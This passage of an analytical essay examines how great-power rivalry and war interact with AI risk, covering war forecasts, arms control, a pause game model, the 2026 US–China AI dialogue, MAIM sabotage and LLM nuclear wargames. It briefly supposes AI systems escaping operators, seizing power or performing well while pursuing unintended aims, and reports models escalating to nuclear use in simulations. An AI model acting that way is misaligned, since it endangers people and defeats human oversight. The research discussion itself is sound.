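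These crowd forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. Users gave the same 31% chance to a non-test nuclear detonation before 2035 and to a nuclear detonation in war by 2050. The first question also counts accidents and terrorism, but the second covers fifteen more years. At the lower end, five members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, reviewed Clare's estimates and put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5% and of an extinction-level war at 0.1%.

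### What has changed since these estimates

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but such a promise would not include inspections.

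Without a cap, both countries can load stored warheads onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new forces. China's arsenal is also very likely to grow, according to 80,000 Hours. The world still has only about 10,000 warheads, down from more than 64,000 in 1986. The end of the treaty probably raises the likely death toll of a nuclear war more than the chance of one, although less inspection also makes it easier for each side to misjudge the other. Forecasters in 2022 and 2024 knew when the treaty would expire, so a large upward correction to their estimates now would partly double-count its effect.

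The number of armed conflicts has also risen. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps one of the main international counts, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its series began in 1946. This does not by itself justify raising every rate for war, because most of these conflicts are civil wars, and a conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to count. Clare's model uses new wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The record count is better evidence that governments are failing to contain violence than that great powers are about to fight each other.

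### Choosing a rate to plan with

The table converts the main estimates into yearly rates by spreading each risk evenly over the forecast period. The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Outcome | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war of any size | Clare's model: 45% in 77 years | 0.8% |
| Great-power war of any size | 80,000 Hours: one in three before 2050 | 1.5% |
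| Great-power war of any size | Samotsvety: 23.5% this century | 0.35% |
| Nuclear war killing over 10 million | 2024 study: 1% to 5% by 2045 | 0.05% to 0.25% |
| Nuclear catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity | 2022 tournament: 4% to 8% by 2100 | 0.05% to 0.1% |
| Extinction-level war | 80,000 Hours: 0.025% to 1% this century | 0.0003% to 0.01% |
| Existential catastrophe from all non-AI risks | Ord: about 9% in a century | 0.09% |

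For a ten-year plan, 1% a year is a reasonable central estimate of the risk of great-power war, with 0.3% and 2% as alternatives to test. Such a war matters for AI planning mainly because even a limited one could change how governments develop and control AI. To estimate the direct harm of waiting, a planner who cares about mass death should use the catastrophe rates, which add up to between 0.5% and 2.5% over ten years for nuclear war alone.

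For a planner who cares only about extinction, the estimated background risk is much smaller and much less certain. On Ord's figures, waiting ten years carries about a 0.9% existential risk from everything except AI, mostly from pandemics and unspecified dangers. The pandemic risk could be higher if AI helps people make pathogens, as forecasts suggest it will.

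## How rivalry and war between great powers change AI risk

Rivalry between great powers can affect AI even if they never fight each other. A government that expects a war may hurry its AI programme, hide what it finds and hand decisions to machines years before any fighting starts. A war would add to these pressures, although it might also slow AI by cutting off the supply of chips.

### How conflict makes AI more dangerous

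The most obvious effect of rivalry is haste. Developers need time to test a system, work out why it fails and fix it, and a government that thinks its rival is three months behind will allow less time than one that thinks its rival is years behind. Clare noted that leaders make larger and riskier bets on military technology when they think war is likely. They could also spend much more. In 2022, every great power was spending less than a tenth of its economy on its armed forces, whereas Germany and the Soviet Union each put about three-quarters of theirs into the Second World War at its height.

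Haste has weakened the safeguards on dangerous machines before. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how the US Air Force rushed its new Minuteman missiles onto alert at a base in Montana during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without permission. An AI laboratory that had to deploy a system before its safeguards were ready would take a similar risk.

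Secrecy has mixed effects. It stops researchers in different countries from learning about each other's failures, and it makes promises hard to check. But it may also make a race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which competitors skimp more on safety when they know too much about each other's progress. A team that knows it is just behind has the most to gain from skimping. It would probably be best to share safety failures and keep progress private, but governments tend to hide both when tensions are high.

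War also leads armies to use poorly understood AI systems. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the war in Ukraine has cut the time needed to develop military AI from years to months. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, or more than one a minute. Armies that get used to this pace will find it harder to slow down and check a later, more capable system that, unlike Avengers, might try to seize power.

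An unreliable weapon can lose a battle, so conflict could make commanders more wary of new AI. That caution would protect against failures that show up in combat, but it would do much less against a system that performed well while pursuing aims its makers hadn't intended.

Finally, hostile governments find it harder to reach agreements. Clare gave the example of a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The United States and Russia had reportedly held up progress on the treaty. He expected tension to also hinder agreements on pandemics and new technologies, but he was very unsure how much.

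### Effects that could make AI safer

When the world is divided, countries try a wider range of policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clare thought that COVID-19 could have been even worse if every country had adopted a policy like that of the United States. This argument applies poorly to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each have a 10% chance of choosing a disastrous approach to AI safety. If they always choose the same approach, there is a 10% chance that both fail. If they choose independently, the chance that both fail drops to 1%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 19%. One runaway system might be enough to endanger everybody, in which case diversity nearly doubles the risk. Diversity helps more with problems that stay within borders, such as a bad response to job losses.

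Governments that expect an attack also spend more on defence. Protecting computer networks and guarding AI models against theft would hinder foreign spies, and perhaps an AI system trying to escape its operators. Clare thought that a tense world could be safer overall if its defences prevented enough accidents to outweigh the attacks that succeeded.

War might bring AI laboratories under tighter state control. A single government programme could replace several companies racing each other, keep its models away from terrorists and order work to stop. But the officials in charge would still want to beat the foreign rival, and fewer outsiders could object if they went too fast. A small group that controlled the country's only advanced AI would also find it easier to seize power. State control therefore looks clearly helpful against theft and misuse by outsiders, but it is doubtful whether it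 would reduce other AI risks.

### Clare's three pathways

Clare sorted the routes from great-power conflict to existential catastrophe into three groups.

1. Tension makes other risks worse. Governments cooperate less and develop dangerous weapons faster, even if they never fight.
2. A war causes the catastrophe directly, with nuclear weapons or with something that doesn't exist yet.
3. A war combines with another risk. It might leave the survivors too weak to handle the next disaster, or let the winner impose its values on the world permanently.

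He built a numerical model of the routes that involve new weapons, nuclear war and the aftermath of war. Most of the risk in the model came from new weapons, which could include military AI. He thought it more likely than not that a transformative weapon would appear this century. He put the chance that somebody would use such a weapon, if one appeared, at 5% to 30% without a great-power war and 30% to 70% with one. He put the chance that its use would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.1% to 15% without a war and 0.5% to 25% with one.

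Multiplying the low figures gives a 0.005% chance of catastrophe without a war and 0.15% with one, a thirtyfold increase. The high figures give 4.5% and 17.5%, only about a fourfold increase. So even if Clare's ranges are right, we still know little about how much a war would raise the risk.

Clare thought the aftermath of a war mattered far less. He gave a 1% chance that a war would end in a totalitarian takeover of the world, and a 1% chance that such a regime would then be permanent, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. The estimate for permanence looks low if the winner has advanced AI. Clare pointed out that a regime could use better surveillance to crush dissent, and that AI rulers would not die, which removes the succession crises that have brought down dictatorships. Raising that estimate to 10% would make the combined chance 1 in 1,000.

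Clare estimated a total 1% to 2% chance of existential catastrophe from great-power war by 2100. This excludes the effects of tension between great powers, which he didn't understand well enough to model usefully. Tension might hinder cooperation and speed up weapons development, but it might also lead to better defences and more varied policies.

That was a reasonable decision, but it makes the total easy to misread. New weapons account for more than 99% of the risk in the model partly because the model leaves out tension. Several academics whom Clare consulted disliked the model, and he agreed that it did little to explain how a tense world differs from a relaxed one. He also noted that his total fits Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for a tenth of existential risk, which Ord puts at one in six. This agreement is weak evidence for the total, because both figures are guesses and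 Clare knew Ord's.

### Smaller wars

Most wars are not between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues studied these smaller wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, in which outside powers arm opposing sides. They asked whether smaller wars are a much less important source of catastrophe than great-power war, or whether the two are within a factor of ten of each other in importance. They split the question into three hypotheses: that smaller wars make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI.

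For direct escalation to great-power war, they multiply four quantities:

rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that diplomacy defuses).

Kempkey and colleagues label the result as the probability of great-power war given a smaller war, but it is a rate of great-power wars, because the formula includes the rate of smaller wars. Suppose two suitable wars start each year, great powers take opposing sides in 25% of them, 10% of those escalate dangerously, and diplomacy defuses 90% of the dangerous cases. The result is 0.5% a year. If diplomacy defused only 80%, the result would double to 1%. These inputs are invented, but they show why Kempkey and colleagues care so much about whether crisis management keeps working.

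The main evidence against the view that proxy wars carry a high risk of escalation is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars took place and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. People who hold this view reply that the risk was high and the superpowers managed it, sometimes only just. We can't tell from this record who is right. If there were forty proxy wars and each had a 2% chance of escalating, there was still about a 45% chance that none would.

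A second formula multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by a factor representing the effect of smaller wars. A factor of 1 means they have no effect. This formula covers harm that builds up even if no single war escalates. In Africa's Sahel region, for example, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries, which changed the balance between outside powers there.

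For terrorism, the formula is

expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity.

Wars mostly affect the success rate, because fighters learn practical skills they couldn't get from a manual or a chatbot. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have since reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, though most of the growth in attacks came before that. So far, these fighters have brought home human skills rather than advanced AI, but AI capabilities could later spread by the same routes.

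Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative of the three links, and they don't put numbers on it. A government in a long civil war might rush AI into service, or let it run intelligence and supply because trained officials had fled or died. If the system had harmful aims, it would then have more information and authority to pursue them. Outsiders might not see the problem, might not realise AI had caused it, or might not be able to reach the computers safely.

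Every step in this argument could be wrong. A government might keep humans in charge, AI could strengthen a weak administration by improving its records, and satellite images could make a war zone easier to watch. The argument also depends on smaller states or armed groups getting very capable AI, perhaps by downloading publicly released models.

The study also leaves open how the danger from smaller wars compares with the danger from great-power war. Its ratings, such as "likely", describe whether a risk will rise, not by how much. It still concludes that the burden of argument should shift to people who think smaller wars matter little. That goes further than the evidence allows, because a small effect and a large one could receive the same rating. The study is a good reason to investigate smaller wars, but it doesn't yet justify moving money to them from work on great-power conflict.

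### Comparing war with tension

Ord measures a risk factor as the risk as things stand minus the risk without the factor, and this formula can be used to compare war with tension. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Chance of it | AI risk without it | AI risk with it | Added to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.75 points |
| High tension | 60% | 14% | 22% | 4.8 points |

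The last column is the chance of the condition multiplied by the rise in AI risk. War adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 percentage points, and tension adds 0.60 × 8 = 4.8. Tension adds more because it is twelve times as likely, even though war has nearly twice the effect when it happens.

For war to matter as much as tension, its chance would have to be 32% per decade, far above the 5% or so implied by Clare's estimate of a 35% chance by 2100. The two would also matter equally if tension raised AI risk by 1.25 points instead of 8. The result depends on the size of tension's effect on AI risk, which nobody has measured. If better defences cancelled out the effects of haste, tension would add nothing, and Clare wasn't confident that its overall effect was harmful.

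The two rows also can't describe the same world, because the first implies a total AI risk of 15.75% and the second 18.8%. One way to combine them is to assume that war breaks out only when tension is already high. There is then a 40% chance of calm, with an AI risk of 14%; a 55% chance of tension without war, with a risk of 22%; and a 5% chance of war, with a risk of 30%. Total AI risk is 19.2%.

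In this version, preventing war but leaving the tension in place lowers AI risk by only 0.4 points, because the years of war would have been dangerous anyway. Removing the tension, which also removes the war, lowers AI risk by 5.2 points. Cutting the chance of high tension from 60% to 55%, with the chance of war unchanged, would lower AI risk as much as preventing war altogether. War would still kill people directly, so these results are not a reason to neglect it.

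### When a pause serves a state's own interest

If tension between great powers does raise AI risk, better relations lower that risk, even if diplomats never discuss AI. Better relations would also make it easier to agree on a pause, which critics usually oppose on the grounds that whichever state stopped first would lose to the other.

Roussel and colleagues used game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could still be in each state's interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

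In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, each state gets −*C*, so at *C* = 2 a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

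A state prefers to pause, if its rival is also pausing, when *C* is at least

(*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when *C* is at least

(*sW* / (1 − *s*)) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *s*, set at 0.85, is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing helps and equals (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take.

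For two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, these formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If the loss from catastrophe is below 1.6, both states race. If it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise.

Better relations help because *W* partly reflects hostility. A state that expects decent treatment after losing has less reason to race. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence also helps. Doubling *σ* to 0.2, with *W* at 1, lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

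Unequal states have a different problem, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader is far enough ahead to pause, but pausing gives the other state a chance to catch up by racing. If the leader would win 88% of contests in which both states made the same choice, this happens when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

The model makes pausing look better than it probably is. In the model, a "pause" means slower development that can still eventually produce superintelligence but has no chance of causing a catastrophe. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, a state would gain less by pausing. The game also has only one round, so it leaves out inspections of rival laboratories and promises broken later. The 15% risk from racing is an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

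Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more plausible. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. It shows growing concern, but not that any leader considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The narrower, useful lesson is that if both governments are between the two thresholds, a race would result from mistrust, and talks could prevent it.

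### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China made AI part of their regular trade consultations and held the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which use different names for the dialogue. The Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and his officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI.

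On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could reduce the damage from haste without requiring either side to slow down, since better tests help whoever uses them.

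Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

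The word "major" also excludes many decisions. A system like Avengers doesn't launch operations, but it shapes thousands of smaller decisions that humans may approve without much thought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to people.

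Trump said he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI more generally. When an interviewer asked what these would be, he said the two of them hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. He has also promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The two governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN.

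Rivalry over chips has continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the moratorium model, a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. The chip limits could therefore make a joint pause harder to reach, even if they slow China down.

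The dialogue has not limited AI development in either country, and the incident channel may be its most useful result so far. If an AI system in one country accidentally attacked networks in the other, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before anyone retaliated, though this would work only if the people receiving the explanation believed it.

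## How AI progress changes the risk of war

AI progress could make a war between great powers more likely. A government might attack to stop a rival from getting too far ahead in AI. Advances in AI might also make a government doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, or leave it only minutes to decide whether one had begun. But AI could also help prevent wars, mainly by giving governments better information about each other.

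### Preventive war

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list it among five ways that AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let its holder take over the world a decisive strategic advantage. If governments believe that AGI would bring such an advantage, each has a reason to attack before its rival gets there. The reason is stronger if the rival can't credibly promise not to use its lead, and such a promise would be hard to make because nobody could enforce it once the rival was ahead.

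A simple inequality shows what the attacker would have to believe. An attack looks worthwhile only if

*s* × *d* × *D* > *F*.

Here *d* is the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage without an attack, *s* is the chance that an attack would prevent this, *D* is how bad it would be to live under the rival's domination, and *F* is how bad the war would be. If *d* is 20% and *s* is 50%, attacking is worthwhile only if the war would be less than a tenth as bad as domination, which few leaders would think of a nuclear war.

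Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons for doubt involving three of these quantities. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps *d* low in their minds. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, so *s* could be low too. Bombing data centres might work better, but the leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so *F* could be enormous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity.

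They also think these doubts could fade. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a shift in the strategic balance. If a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate, *d* would jump, perhaps within weeks. Disbelief already looks like the weakest of the three protections. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. That falls well short of a belief in world domination, but he clearly isn't dismissing the technology. More reassuringly, Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet.

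The risk of preventive war would be low in most years and much higher in the months when one government thought another was about to develop advanced AI. A planner who adds a little to the roughly 1% yearly chance of great-power war will therefore underestimate the danger in those months.

A crisis over Taiwan is a more plausible route to war than a surprise attack on data centres. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war. For that to happen, both governments would only have to become less willing to back down in their existing dispute, without anyone deciding on a preventive war.

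### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of preventive attack to promote stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would make the bid. To keep the sabotage from growing into a war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection of their AI programmes.

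The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, when the evidence is still ambiguous. From outside, a training run for a system that could give its owner a decisive advantage may look the same as one for a better coding assistant.

Several critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the proposal needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues question whether a state would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over its AI, citing Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and a working paper on preventive attack from the research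 organisation RAND. They also note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme.

In terms of the inequality, MAIM needs sabotage that is likely to work and unlikely to start a war, but those requirements conflict. Quiet interference with a training run is fairly safe but may delay the project by only a few weeks. Bombing the data centre would delay it much longer but might bring nuclear retaliation. MAIM also conflicts with good security, because protecting models from thieves and terrorists makes a rival less confident that it could sabotage them, which gives it more reason to act early.

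Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, with "carefully crafted deterrence measures" as a possible addition. Putting cooperation first seems better, because the inspections that would keep MAIM stable require much of the same trust as an agreement to slow down, and an agreement doesn't depend on anyone being willing to bomb a nuclear power.

### Finding submarines and missiles

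A nuclear arsenal deters a surprise attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. States therefore hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile road launchers. AI may become very good at finding these by picking out faint signals in huge amounts of satellite, radar and sonar data. An attacker who knew where all the weapons were could destroy most of them at once, and a strong missile defence might stop the rest.

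The attacker would need a very high success rate. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all four only about 6% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 66%, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survives to fire on the attacker's cities. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the defender's chances, since a new method that found one submarine would probably find the others.

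The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Defenders can use AI too, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AGI might make nuclear weapons harder to destroy in some respects. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the balance of AI capabilities probably won't affect how risky escalation looks to governments. But that judgement concerns machine learning in military networks, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

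Deterrence could weaken even if nobody finds a submarine. A government that suspects its submarines can be tracked may raise its alert level or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. Its rival can't easily reassure it, because the rival has no good way to prove that it doesn't know where the submarines are. I think this fear is a more pressing danger than actual detection, since it requires no technical breakthrough.

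### Less time and worse information

AI also speeds up fighting, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. This pressure may lead some governments to automate decisions they would prefer to make themselves. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to launch its missiles after an attack had destroyed its leadership. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. CSIS warns of a related risk, in which one side attacks the other's military networks to weaken its AI, and the resulting loss of information triggers a dead hand.

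Several governments have promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, and Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, expects large nuclear states to leave the final decision mostly to humans. Despite these promises and the Trump–Xi agreement on human involvement, a leader who is short of time may still rely on what the software recommends. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that even programs with no obvious nuclear role, such as image recognition or a language model used for planning, can amplify the effects of other information on nuclear decisions. Small errors in several such programs could compound.

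AI may also make governments more likely to misjudge their chances of winning a war. In Fearon's theory of war, such misjudgments can prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose two states want the same territory, each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning it by force, and war would cost each of them 5% of the territory's value. Each will hold out for at least 55%, and no division of the territory can give both sides that much. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would settle for 45% and they could make a deal.

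There is no accepted way to count AI as one counts missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so rivals can easily disagree about who is stronger. Secret cyberattacks make this worse. A state that has planted malicious code in its opponent's networks has good reason to feel confident, but it can't explain why without giving the opponent a chance to remove the code. Rendall and colleagues expect the opponent to enter a confrontation without knowing that its networks are compromised.

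### Payne's simulated crises

Early tests of language models suggest that leaders who take advice from AI in a crisis may be advised to escalate. All five models tested in one wargame showed some form of escalation, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, later reviewed the work and reported that the models were more aggressive than the experts.

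In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, publicly announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

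Reports of the experiment differ on what happened in 95% of the games. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to threats and alerts. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne saying that almost all games involved battlefield nuclear weapons. The paper contains both figures. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made nuclear signals, and in 20 of the 21, at least one side took an action that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In the one game without such use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns.

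The figure for nuclear use may be a little too high, because Payne's category covers a limited nuclear strike and everything above it, including two actions that only threaten an attack on cities. He mentions three occasions when such threats came before any nuclear weapon had been used. Even if these happened in three separate games that escalated no further, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still have included a nuclear strike.

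The models behaved quite differently from each other, and deadlines mattered a great deal. The table leaves out wins in games a model played against itself.

| Model | Reached Payne's level for tactical use | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

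GPT-5.2 reached the level for tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that training had made the model restrained, but that this restraint failed when defeat looked certain. He can't prove this from outside OpenAI. A military that tested such a model only in open-ended crises would badly misjudge how it behaves.

All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that both games then ended immediately, so the model had no chance to respond to the accident.

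No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Nuclear threats and strikes also rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents backed down after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, including signals, and after 14% to 18% of those at the level of tactical use, depending on which of the paper's two counts is used. Axios and Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), give 25% as the figure for nuclear use, but in the paper that figure includes signals.

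### What the games rewarded

The rules explain at least some of this aggression. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides another reason to use one. The models didn't see the numbers behind the options, but they saw the results of earlier turns. In one scenario, the models were also told that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that never used nuclear weapons would have been ignoring its instructions.

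In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found a very different pattern in a small test. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, setting their own goals and describing their moves in their own words. The players avoided war, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. But they used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

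They ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. Those runs would cost little, and they should come before anyone draws conclusions about whether AI generally tends to escalate.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a reply by Leo Keay published by the London defence think tank RUSI, used more realistic scenarios. Keay simulated a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war in 2035 involving the United States, China and Russia. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival as a state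 was in doubt. The strikes usually stayed limited, and most of the simulated wars ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

Keay and Payne disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because limited nuclear use was much more common than all-out war in both sets of simulations. Keay doesn't report how many runs included nuclear use, so we can't compare that rate with Payne's 95%.

Keay says that exercises with human players led him to the same conclusions, but this may not be independent support. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports on one such exercise, whose scenario began three weeks into a war in 2030. The Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that ran it, describes follow-up simulations that used a single language model trained on data from the exercise. If these are the simulations in the RUSI article, their results would be expected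 to match the exercise because the model was trained on its data. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) uses the exercise to argue for stronger American nuclear forces in the region.

None of these simulations can show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. In an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about the people who fight wars. Running more games doesn't solve the problem, because every copy of a model has the same biases. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. The results also can't be checked against a real case, because great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other.

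The simulations are still useful for studying the advice that officials might receive from AI. Payne accepts that nobody is giving ChatGPT control of nuclear weapons, but he expects models to support human strategists and help with combat decisions below the nuclear level. A model that never suggests a concession would be dangerous in either role. The tests so far show that models can behave this way under some simulation rules, which is reason enough to test any system before it advises a government.

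### How AI could prevent wars

The case that AI lowers the risk of war relies mostly on argument. Before turning to the dangers, Rendall and colleagues suggest that economic growth could ease conflicts over scarce resources, and that AGI could supply information, help monitor arms control agreements, and reason without the biases and emotions that distort human judgement. They report no trials of these ideas.

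Better intelligence about an opponent's intentions has perhaps the strongest theoretical support, because it could correct the misjudgements that lead to war in Fearon's theory. Payne's experiment gives some evidence on whether current AI could help, since the models had to predict each other's moves. On Payne's scale, Claude's predictions fell within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%.

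Those results are less impressive than they sound. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 on the scale and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that predicted sanctions would count as accurate even if its opponent launched such an assault. The models also failed when accuracy mattered most. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. A government that trusted the model because of its good average record would have been unprepared for that attack.

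AI could help verify treaties by comparing satellite images over time and flagging new silos, launchers or factories for human inspectors. This would be especially valuable now that no treaty limits American and Russian long-range weapons. But some of the same techniques would help an attacker, because software has to find a rival's mobile missiles to count them reliably, and a state that can find them all at once can target them. Treaties would need to limit how often each side looks, or delay the images, so that inspectors could count the missiles without knowing where they are now.

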